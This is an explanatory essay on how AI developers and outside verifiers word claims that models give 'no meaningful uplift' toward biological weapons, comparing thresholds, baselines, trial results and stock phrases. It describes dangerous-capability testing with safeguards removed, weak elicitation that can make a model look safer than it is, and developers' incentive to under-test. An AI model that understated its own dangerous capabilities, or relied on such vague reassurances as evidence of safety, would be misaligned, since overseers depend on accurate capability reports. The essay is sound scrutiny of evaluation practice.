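# "No meaningful uplift": how to read, test and write reassurances about AI and biological weapons

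## What the reassurance is and why its wording matters

Companies that build large AI models test them for knowledge and skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. They usually report the outcome to the public in a sentence or two, saying that the model gives "no meaningful uplift", or nothing "beyond publicly available information". Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. The companies keep most of the test results private because publishing them could help an attacker, so officials, journalists and customers must rely almost entirely on the wording.

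One such sentence appeared in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied one with ChatGPT. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, denied that Esvelt's chat would "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One of them, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, said that chats with logistical detail, including Esvelt's, could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack.

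Kuhn and the spokesperson may not disagree, because "someone" in OpenAI's sentence can be read in more than one way. The sentence could well be true of an untrained person with a grudge, who would still lack the laboratory skill for most of the job. But if "someone" is a trained virologist who is stuck on one part of it, help with that part may be what matters, and Kuhn's remark is then a reason to think the sentence false. The article also uses the same adverb for the opposite claim, reporting that dozens of experts told the newspaper AI is one of several advances that have "meaningfully increased" the risk of a biological attack.

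### The documents and the people behind the sentence

Most reassurances start from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a description of an ability that calls for safeguards once a model reaches it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in every policy it covered. The safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what the released model will help with.

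All of these frameworks cover biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the emphasis: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper materials and equipment have weakened a barrier that used to protect the public. The post also describes how Anthropic applied a threshold to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. After testing the model, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would uplift people with basic scientific or technical training, so it switched on stricter protections, including automatic filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of content.

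Developers report their test results in a system card (sometimes called a model card or model report), which they publish with the model. Reflection AI, for example, rated its new model "Limited" for biological weapons in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It defined that rating as "no material shift" in the balance between offence and defence, and no "material" expansion of the threat, relative to comparable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

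Sometimes a verifier, a body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews withheld evidence, also makes a public statement. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with a layer of biological content filtering switched off. It reported that on its question sets the model exceeded all the human experts' scores. That finding is useful, but it is about the model's answers, and somebody still has to judge what it means for a person with bad intentions.

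Even the word "uplift" means different things to different organisations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usages. RAND, an American think tank, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK government's AI institute ties the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. In OpenAI's sense, "no uplift" would mean only that the new model is no better than the old one.

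### Why readers get an adjective instead of a table

In most empirical work, a reader who doubts the word "significant" can check the results. Here the results may be dangerous to publish, because a transcript that proves a model can help an attacker would also help an attacker who read it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, asked The New York Times to leave out the name of the pathogen and other specifics of what the chatbot had told him. Esvelt withheld some of his conversations entirely. But Relman also declined to name the chatbot, because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The danger of publishing the results does not obviously justify that kind of secrecy.

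Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, tried to work out how far the danger of publishing test details explains why companies leave them out. They reviewed eight companies' published biological tests for Epoch AI, a research group, and concluded that danger is part of the reason but is unlikely to be "the full story". Their best example is a trial in which Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25 percent, which put the threshold at 125 percent, and Anthropic did not explain in the system card whether a score could exceed 100. Explaining the scoring range seems unlikely to help an attacker. Ho and Berg also found details missing about who had probed the models for weaknesses and whether the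 testers had tried hard enough to draw out what the models could do. They wrote that they could do little more than take the companies' word.

In some cases there was little to withhold. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a controlled trial on human participants, in groups of eight to ten. (The count did not cover every trial ever run, since Ho and Berg mention an earlier one of Meta's Llama 3.) For four of the eight companies they covered, Ho and Berg found no public information on whether anyone had run biological tests.

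These reassurances use "meaningful" where another field would report the size of an effect and its margin of error. "Meaningful", "significant", "material" and "substantial" are elastic qualifiers, words that describe how large something is without giving a size. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments may create "a false sense of security". They are writing about the tests, but a sound test can mislead in the same way if its summary doesn't state how much help the developer would still describe as "no meaningful uplift".

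### Vagueness, ambiguity and omission

People complain that these statements are "vague" when they may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

"Meaningful" is vague in the strict sense that it has no sharp boundary. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry gives no meaningful uplift, and a model that could take a beginner through an entire weapons project plainly does. Testing can't find the point between them where help becomes meaningful, because there isn't one. Someone has to choose a margin, the smallest increase that will count as meaningful, before anyone knows the result.

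A reassurance is ambiguous when it has two distinct meanings, each of which may be precise, and the ambiguous word is usually "significant". Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a laboratory trial in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus, and reports that AI models provided "no significant uplift". To a statistician, this means that the trial did not find a difference clearly larger than chance would produce. Most other people will take it to mean that the difference was too small to matter. Four participants with AI help completed the core tasks, against five who had only the internet, so perhaps both readings are right in this case. But one can be right when the other is wrong, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect and a very large trial can detect an effect too small to matter.

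Omission means leaving out something the comparison needs, most often the actor (who is getting the help) or the baseline (the tools and information that the person without the model is assumed to have). OpenAI's sentence about Esvelt's chat identifies the actor only as "someone" and gives no baseline. Reflection AI does give a baseline, comparable open-weight models, but its definition of "Limited" names no actor. Leaving out the actor matters because a statement that is true of novices could be false of second-year students. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

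A writer can fix one of these faults and leave another in place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, offers developers sample wording that describes a small group of people with at most an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000, and specifies the class of agent they are after. The wording is nearly complete, but the concern it states is still "meaningful assistance". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining "material uplift" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public research or tools allow. This definition sets a baseline, but on its own it covers an increase of any size. The framework leaves the amount to further criteria, such as how reliably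 the model's instructions work.

### Safety-washing and honest imprecision

Critics call reassurances of this kind "safety-washing", which means presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the older name for publicity that overstates a company's care for the environment, and it spread among AI safety researchers in the early 2020s. Some of them use it more narrowly, for passing off gains in a model's general ability as progress on safety. In the broader sense, a company can safety-wash without lying, because it can sincerely believe a claim that its tests don't support.

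Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and friction. For that reason, Ho and Berg would trust outside testers more. But this incentive is not evidence that any particular reassurance is misleading, and there is a respectable case for imprecise wording.

The science is unsettled. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found limited evidence from controlled studies that general-purpose models substantially increase capability beyond what the internet already allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the information is already online, but adds that models let novices find it and put it in context faster. Anthropic's own trials had mixed results. People with access to Claude wrote much better plans than people with only the internet, but in a laboratory pilot with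 eight participants the company saw no evidence of uplift, partly because everybody did surprisingly well. A developer could not justify a precise figure for uplift from this evidence.

Developers also wrote thresholds before they had tests for them. OpenAI had already shared its framework when it explained, in *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation*, that it was developing ways to measure these risks. Stating exact limits can also be hazardous, because a company that announced which steps its model helps with, and by how much, would be telling attackers which product to use and for what.

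A sentence isn't better just because it has no qualifier. In January 2024 a group of researchers concluded that chatbots of this kind "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state. That wording is definite, but Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it might overstate their results, since they had looked specifically at whether people could produce a plan.

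These are real reasons, but they excuse less than a developer might like. Scientific uncertainty justifies giving a wide range or admitting that the developer does not know, but not a confident "no". The hazard argument is a good reason to withhold test questions, transcripts and the particular steps at which a model is useful. It gives little reason to withhold the imagined attacker's level of training, which the sample wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* states without apparent danger.

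It also matters whether a developer uses an imprecise statement to justify more protection or to reassure. Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 was imprecise, but the company treated its uncertainty as a reason for more protection. Ho and Berg judged that precaution largely justified, even though they did not think existing tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. A developer that responds to the same uncertainty by claiming "no meaningful uplift" is offering reassurance about something it does not know. If it has also left out details that it could have published safely, it seems fair to suspect safety-washing, though the claim alone does not prove it.

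### What the industry body concedes

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has acknowledged that the wording is ambiguous. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* sets out the thresholds that six of its member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in May 2025. The Forum wrote that all six qualify the level of uplift as "significant," "meaningful," or "material", though the appendix lists Meta's term as "sufficient", which is no more precise. Because of this ambiguity, it added, "developers must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much should lead to further analysis or safeguards. It thought that this subjectivity could make companies hard to compare, and that a consensus on what "significant" means might be useful.

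The company that writes the threshold also runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is significant. If someone later shows that its model did help, the company can say it meant a larger amount of help, and nobody can prove otherwise from the published sentence.

Anyone judging such a sentence can first check which parts are missing. The next step is to identify the baseline, because the size of a difference means little without one, and then to examine the margin. Only then is it worth asking whether the evidence supports a "no". With an older statement, the reader also needs to check whether the developer has since changed the definition. What the law can enforce and how prescribed phrases have fared in other fields both affect how to draft a statement that outsiders can check later.

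## Taking a reassurance apart

A complete reassurance about uplift has nine parts. Written out, it goes: for actor A, using model version M as drawn out by method E, on task T, compared with baseline B, outcome Y rises by less than margin D, with confidence C, as of a stated date. If Y₁ is the result that people get with the model and Y₀ is the result that similar people get without it, the core of the claim is

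Y₁ − Y₀ < D

and the other parts fix who the people are, what they are doing and how sure the author is. Some developers use the ratio Y₁ ÷ Y₀ instead of the difference, which is fine as long as they say so.

Spokespeople don't use the full form, and leaving parts out doesn't make a reassurance false. But it is a useful checklist for spotting omissions, which a developer can later fill in to suit itself.

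- The actor (A) is the person who gets the help, described by training, money and time. In the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise at the start.
- The model version (M) is what the testers actually ran, including whether its safeguards were on. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub, so a sentence about what Fable will help with may be false of Mythos.
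- The method (E) covers how hard the testers tried to get the model's best work out of it, including the tools and the number of attempts they allowed. Google DeepMind once rescored a model on a test of AI research skill after allowing it several attempts, and the score went from about 0.15 to about 0.72.
- The task (T) is the part of the job that the testers set. A model may help a lot with writing a plan and hardly at all with carrying it out in a laboratory.
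- The baseline (B) is what the person has without the model, and the choice of year alone can change the answer.
- The outcome (Y) is whatever the testers measured, such as a score, a completion rate or the time taken.
- The margin (D) is the smallest rise that will count as meaningful, fixed in advance.
- The confidence (C) is how sure the author is that the true rise is below the margin. A range around the measured result is one way to express it.
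- The date matters because models, attackers' other tools and the developer's own definitions all change. Even a fresh document can lag: the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's report of August 2026 covered events only up to July 15.

### A trial with most of the parts filled in

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together, gives figures that come close to the full form. They are from the trial whose scoring had puzzled Ho and Berg. Participants had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a weapon, and some used Claude models from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

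Against 25 percent for the group with only the internet, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11, and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13. Anthropic put the trial's threshold for its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, at 2.8 times the internet group's score. (This is a lower line than the fivefold one that Ho and Berg questioned.)

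The internet group scored 25 percent, and 2.8 times that is 70, so the question is whether each model's score was below 70 percent. Sonnet 4's range was 31 to 53, well below 70. Opus 4's average was also below 70, but its range was 50 to 76, so the trial could not exclude a rise as large as the margin. This fits Anthropic's decisions, which also drew on other tests. It ruled out the need for the stricter protections for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. The calculation treats the internet group's 25 percent as exact, which it can't be with groups of eight to ten people. Anthropic's summary also didn't define the plus-or-minus figures. If they are standard errors, the usual 95 percent range for Sonnet 4 reaches about 64, which is still below 70.

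The actor and the outcome remain weak even here. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, but "contractor" doesn't describe an attacker. The outcome depends on the measure. Opus 4 made people about two and a half times as good at the task by rubric score, but Anthropic also reported that every participant made critical failures, so it gave no uplift in the number of people who produced a plan free of them. A press officer could honestly write a headline claiming uplift or one claiming none.

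The trial also used an older model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model when it wrote the report, and used the Opus 4 result instead. It explained that it saves these expensive trials for less capable models, where it still has to decide which protections to apply. That seems to me a sensible way to spend money on tests, since Opus 4.6 already had the stricter protections, but it means nobody can quote the figure of two and a half as the uplift from Opus 4.6.

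### What different kinds of sentence claim

A developer that writes "no meaningful uplift" claims to know that any uplift is below some margin, so it should have evidence that would have revealed a larger one. OpenAI's remark about Esvelt's chat and Reflection AI's "no material shift" are claims of the same kind. In its February report, Anthropic also described specialist testing of Claude Sonnet 4 this way, saying that the testers found some improvement along the path to a weapon, "but not significant enough to increase harms". Here Anthropic concedes some uplift and denies only that it mattered. That denial depends on how large an uplift has to be to matter, which the sentence doesn't specify.

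"No definitive evidence of uplift" sounds much the same but claims far less. Someone who had run no tests could write it truthfully. So could a developer with strong but incomplete evidence of uplift, because "definitive" lets the author discount anything short of proof. A claim that there is no evidence is only as informative as the search behind it, so the author needs to describe that search.

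Anthropic did describe one in August 2026, though its purpose was to find misuse, not to measure uplift. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message a person sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety exercises. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

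The account of the search lets a reader assess the phrase "no clearly concerning misuse", which would have been of very little use without it. The obvious weak point is that staff relied on another model, Sonnet 5, to select what they read, so they would have missed any misuse it failed to flag.

"Cannot rule out" describes what the developer knows, so it would be equally true of a dangerous model and of a harmless one that nobody had tested properly. When Anthropic used the phrase about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it at least named the actor, people with basic scientific or technical training. In the February report it described the same decision as being "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". That is a different claim, because a company can be unsure whether a model gives uplift and still be quite sure that safeguards are worth having.

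Other developers have reasoned in the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report which found that several companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out help to novices. This is a sound reason for caution, but a developer can go on using it indefinitely without saying what would settle the question. In September 2026, more than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passed CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having the ability because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively treated" that way. These decisions led to real protections but did not establish how much uplift the models give.

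A developer that reports a threshold "not crossed" is claiming only that at least one of the threshold's conditions was not met, and some thresholds have many conditions. Amazon's, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025, required enough uplift for a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that enabled someone to produce a weapon but not deploy it would stay below that threshold, and so would a model whose help worked only some of the time. Meta's threshold similarly required small groups to carry out complex laboratory work "consistently".

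Google DeepMind used this kind of condition in 2025, when it explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not cross the company's threshold because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". That statement would be true of a model that enabled partial progress, or full progress on only some attempts.

Thresholds can also leave gaps between them. Under Microsoft's three levels in May 2025, a model below "High" could still give an expert with a doctorate "some assistance" with a known threat, which was the definition of "Medium". OpenAI's "High" threshold covered novices and known threats. Its "Critical" threshold covered experts developing highly dangerous novel threats, or a model that could do the whole job without a person. A trained virologist working with a known pathogen fell between the two. Jens Kuhn was worried about a case close to this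 one, because he thought the chats could help skilled biologists. Even if he was right, OpenAI could have truthfully reported that neither threshold was crossed.

The Forum recommended using its members' shared threshold mainly to decide when to do more assessment or add safeguards. It did not intend the threshold as a line between safe and dangerous. "Not crossed" therefore means only that a developer's policy did not require the next step, though that is still useful to know.

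The remaining kind of sentence makes a comparison, typically that a model "does not advance the frontier", meaning that it is no more capable than the best existing ones. For example, xAI removed Grok 4 Fast's safeguards, ran several sets of questions, and concluded in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that the model "approaches but remains below" the dual-use capabilities of Grok 4. (Dual-use capabilities are those that serve both legitimate and harmful work.) This is reassuring only if Grok 4 was safe. But in the same document, xAI cited Brent and McKelvey and wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making biological weapons.

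xAI did publish the scores, which is more than some developers do. Grok 4 Fast got 54.5 percent on the text questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. For scale, Anthropic gives the human expert score on that test as 22.1 percent, though Anthropic was using a version with images and the two figures are not strictly comparable. xAI included no human score and no threshold of its own, so a reader of its document alone could not tell whether 54.5 was high or low. The company did caution that a high score shows more capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

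Comparisons can also form chains. In October 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, because Haiku's abilities in this area were well below those of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and none of those models had reached the threshold. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 5.5 by comparing it with Opus 5.5. For Opus 5.5 it relied on specialists who had probed the model and found that it still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise missed.

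The statement about Haiku 5.5 therefore rests indirectly on some experts' judgments of two larger models. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku itself. The inference is reasonable if a weaker model is weaker at everything that matters, but Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test. Anthropic disclosed this and said it was not worried because Haiku struggled to use those predictions in design work and had trouble with longer research tasks. I think that is an adequate answer for this model. It would be a poor one for a small model trained specially for biology, because readers could learn little from its overall ranking about the one ability they cared about.

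### Statements about risk

Some developers state a level of risk instead of uplift. xAI judged that Grok 4 Fast, with its safeguards taken into account, presented "a low risk for malicious use". In February 2026 Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In September it described the risk from Mythos 5.1, with safeguards in place, as "low but not negligible". The change in wording suggests a higher risk, but readers can't tell how much higher, and the first rating covered all of Anthropic's models while the second covered only one.

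A risk rating combines uplift with the strength of the safeguards, the number of people who might attempt an attack and the harm they could do. A model might give a great deal of uplift and still get a low rating because its filters work well. That may be a good reason to release it, but readers can't infer the uplift from the rating. The rating also depends on which users the filters apply to. In February one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's biological filters, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic vets these users and has reasons to trust them, but a statement about the filtered product does not describe what they can get.

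Anthropic was more careful about the baseline for its February rating than most developers are. It said the rating held both for the risk its models added on top of other developers' models and for the total risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. The two risks can differ a great deal, because ten companies could each truthfully say their model added nothing to what the other nine already offered, even if the ten together had made an attack much easier.

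### Eight statements side by side

The table shows what eight statements specify about five of the nine parts. A dash means that the statement leaves the part open, though the developer may have specified it elsewhere. OpenAI's framework, for instance, used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Readers can combine the two documents, but the developer has not told them to read the statement that way. The entry for o3 refers to OpenAI's 2025 comment that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" to create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold.

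| Statement | Form | Actor | Task | Baseline | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on o3, 2025 | Threshold not crossed | Novices | Creating known threats | — | "meaningfully" | — |
| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Threshold not crossed | — | "key bottleneck stages" | — | "consistently or completely" | — |
| xAI on Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Comparison | — | — | Grok 4 | "below" | — |
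| Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4, February 2026 | Denial of an effect | — | Acquiring and developing a weapon | Other Claude models | "significant enough to increase harms" | — |
| Reflection AI on Beam, 2026 | Denial of an effect | — | — | Comparable open-weight models | "material" | — |
| OpenAI on Esvelt's chat, 2026 | Denial of an effect | "someone" | Causing real-world harm | — | "meaningfully" | — |
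| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Refusal to exclude | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making known weapons | Earlier Claude models | "significant" | "difficult to say with full confidence" |
| Anthropic on Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Comparison | — | Developing novel weapons | Larger Claude models | "below" | "We estimate" |

The margin column contains words but no numbers. The actor is missing from five of the eight rows, or six if "someone" doesn't count. Every baseline given is another AI model, never a person with the internet and a library. Comparing models can show that one is no worse than its predecessors, but not how much any of them help. The confidence column is the emptiest and is filled in only for Anthropic.

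Amazon and Meta have no row because neither had shared its test results by the middle of 2025. Amazon said it had done some adversarial testing of its Nova models, and Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological threats. Saying only that tests took place is weaker than any of the five forms, since it does not include a finding.

### Whether the test results support the sentence

A reader can fill some of the gaps from the system card, but still has to judge whether the results there justify the claim. Outside critics have argued that in 2025 they mostly did not, because developers reported strong results and then drew a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other.

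OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said that one was "reaching saturation", meaning that o3 scored close to the top of the scale. On the other three, o3 matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were on the cusp of the threshold. It did not explain why these scores put the models just below the threshold rather than above it, or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

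Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up about 80 percent of DeepMind's biological tests, compared with roughly half of OpenAI's and 40 percent of Anthropic's. They think such tests have advantages, since outsiders can inspect example questions and compare scores between companies. But the tests measure what a model knows, whereas "does not enable progress" is a claim about what a person could do with the model.

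Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4. The critics replied that a model can still be dangerous even if it is less capable than another dangerous model.

They also doubted that developers were getting the best performance from their own models. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If so, a reader can't tell which score is closer to what a determined user would achieve. These were not biological tests, but a weakness in method E can make a model look safe in any field.

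The first of two serious replies is that high scores mean less than they seem to. Existing tests rarely require a model to keep track of a project for months or learn as it goes, so a model could do very well on them and still be of limited use to an attacker. On this view, developers are right to set very demanding thresholds. Anthropic made a related point in its February report, where it acknowledged that its models performed strongly on the tests but found it hard to say how much they would help in a real project. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much depends on hands-on skill, and the tests had to use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

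This argument convincingly shows that a high score does not prove danger, but the same gap between test and reality means the results can't prove safety either.

The other reply is that reporting has improved, at least at one company. Anthropic's February report gave thresholds for several of its results, so readers could check how close the models came. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic kept under its lighter protections, scored 0.76 on one long virology task with a threshold of 0.8. Readers who think that is too close can now dispute a specific result. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where every model beat the human experts, Anthropic said that it reported the score only to track the trend, so readers know not to treat it as the basis for the decision. Critics had asked for this kind of information, and publishing it does not seem to have revealed anything dangerous.

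### What verifiers' sentences claim

Verifiers use stock phrases too, and readers reasonably give theirs more weight. Anthropic wrote that METR's testing of both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The assessment was about automated AI research, but the phrase would mean the same in biology. Findings are consistent with a claim if they do not contradict it. If a verifier had time only for a short test that could not distinguish a model just under the threshold from one just over it, the findings would be consistent with both "crossed" and "not crossed". The phrase is also Anthropic's description of METR's findings, and a developer's paraphrase is weaker evidence than the verifier's own conclusion.

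METR's own conclusions can be much sharper. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, in the February report, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to material that Anthropic had not published, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging the argument, and the risk could still have been very low. METR (2026) later published an updated version alongside the original, with appendices that explain how it did the review and what it changed. If more verifiers did that, outsiders could see whether a verdict had softened and why.

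The meaning of "we agree" depends on what the reviewer saw. One group of outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross CB-2, but said they were relying on the public evidence. People who find a developer's published account persuasive have checked the reasoning but made no new observations of the model, so a reader shouldn't count their agreement as a second test.

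The reviewers' objections are more informative than their agreement. They noted that the determination depended heavily on the judgment of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three commented on chemical weapons. They estimated that the human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look less able than it was. They were also troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders access to a version of the model for other risks. They wanted an outside assessor to have all the unpublished data behind the decision and the chance to ask follow-up questions, and they cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example.

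SecureBio is well placed to do this, but Anthropic has already consulted it on how an attack might unfold and developed some long virology tasks with its help. That is reasonable, since few organisations have the necessary expertise. But a reviewer that helped shape the tests may share the developer's assumptions about which tasks matter, which would make its agreement weaker evidence that those assumptions are right. A verifier can deal with most of this problem by disclosing its earlier role next to its conclusion.

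A verifier that writes "no concerns identified" is making a claim about the evidence it found, just as a developer is when it writes "no definitive evidence". The reader needs to know how long the verifier tested the model, which version it had, whether the safeguards were off and what would have counted as a concern. A verifier could write the same words after an afternoon with the public product or a month with the unfiltered model. Readers can also check whether anyone was asked to do an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

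Adopting the developer's threshold can also mislead readers, even when the reviewer has better access, if nobody states how large an increase would count as significant. Suppose a model raises the success rate on some task from 10 percent to 30 percent, and the developer calls this "not significant". A reviewer who has seen all the evidence, but would worry only at a rise of 50 points, can sincerely write "we agree". An official who would worry at a rise of five points then reads this as independent confirmation that there is nothing to worry about. The same problem applies to CB-2, which in the version Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Two experts could watch the same sessions and disagree about how much substitution is enough.

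A verifier can avoid this problem by stating its own margin, or by reporting what it measured and letting the developer choose the adjective. SecureBio did the second when it reported that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the human experts' scores on its questions. SecureBio did not specify the actor or the margin, but it did specify the comparison, and OpenAI could not later reinterpret the finding by explaining what it had meant by "significant".

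## Fixing the comparison: what "beyond publicly available information" leaves open

A developer that says its model adds nothing "beyond publicly available information" needs to date that baseline and say whether it includes other AI models. What the public can get changes from year to year, and since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 it has included AI models that answer questions about biology. Companies have made these choices differently, and the choice alone can make the same test result look alarming or trivial.

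### The baselines in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline that predates today's chatbots, defining the High threshold as meaningful help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This favours caution, because the uplift includes everything that AI has added since 2021, whoever built it. It can also include progress unrelated to AI, such as newer papers and cheaper equipment. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI still gave a new biology model a High rating at the end of October.

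OpenAI tends to omit the 2021 baseline when it restates its threshold. The system card for *ChatGPT agent*, for example, gives the "defined threshold" as whether the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses two baselines in one table. The lowest tier is for models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and the next is for models that meaningfully help novices compared with the tools of 2021. But search engines now often answer with text written by AI, so a model could fit both tiers if it were barely better than today's search engines and far better than those of 2021.

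Anthropic has changed its baseline more than once. The first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) compared its models with "today's baseline level of risk" from sources such as search engines and textbooks. That baseline could rise if dangerous information became easier to find, but Anthropic excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the comparison was with "2023-level online resources". It isn't clear whether those include the chatbots of 2023, and GPT-4 was online for most of that year. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons describes a world with "only" the best AI models of 2023, so that baseline does include them. The threshold for known weapons, in the same table, doesn't specify a year.

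When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described uplift even more loosely, as help that attackers could not have got "from other sources", such as search engines. A rival's chatbot is also another source, so the wording could be read as a return to the comparison that Anthropic ruled out in 2023, though Anthropic probably did not mean it that way.

Amazon's threshold doesn't specify a year either. It covers uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and a free chatbot is a publicly available tool. Amazon's paper *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* uses a narrower, more cautious interpretation, in which the comparison group had internet access through "a traditional search engine". But a later team could give the comparison group a rival's chatbot, find much less uplift, and still comply with the policy's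 wording.

The remaining option is to compare a model with those already released. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, with a study of the worst harm they might enable. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3. The researchers thought it might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

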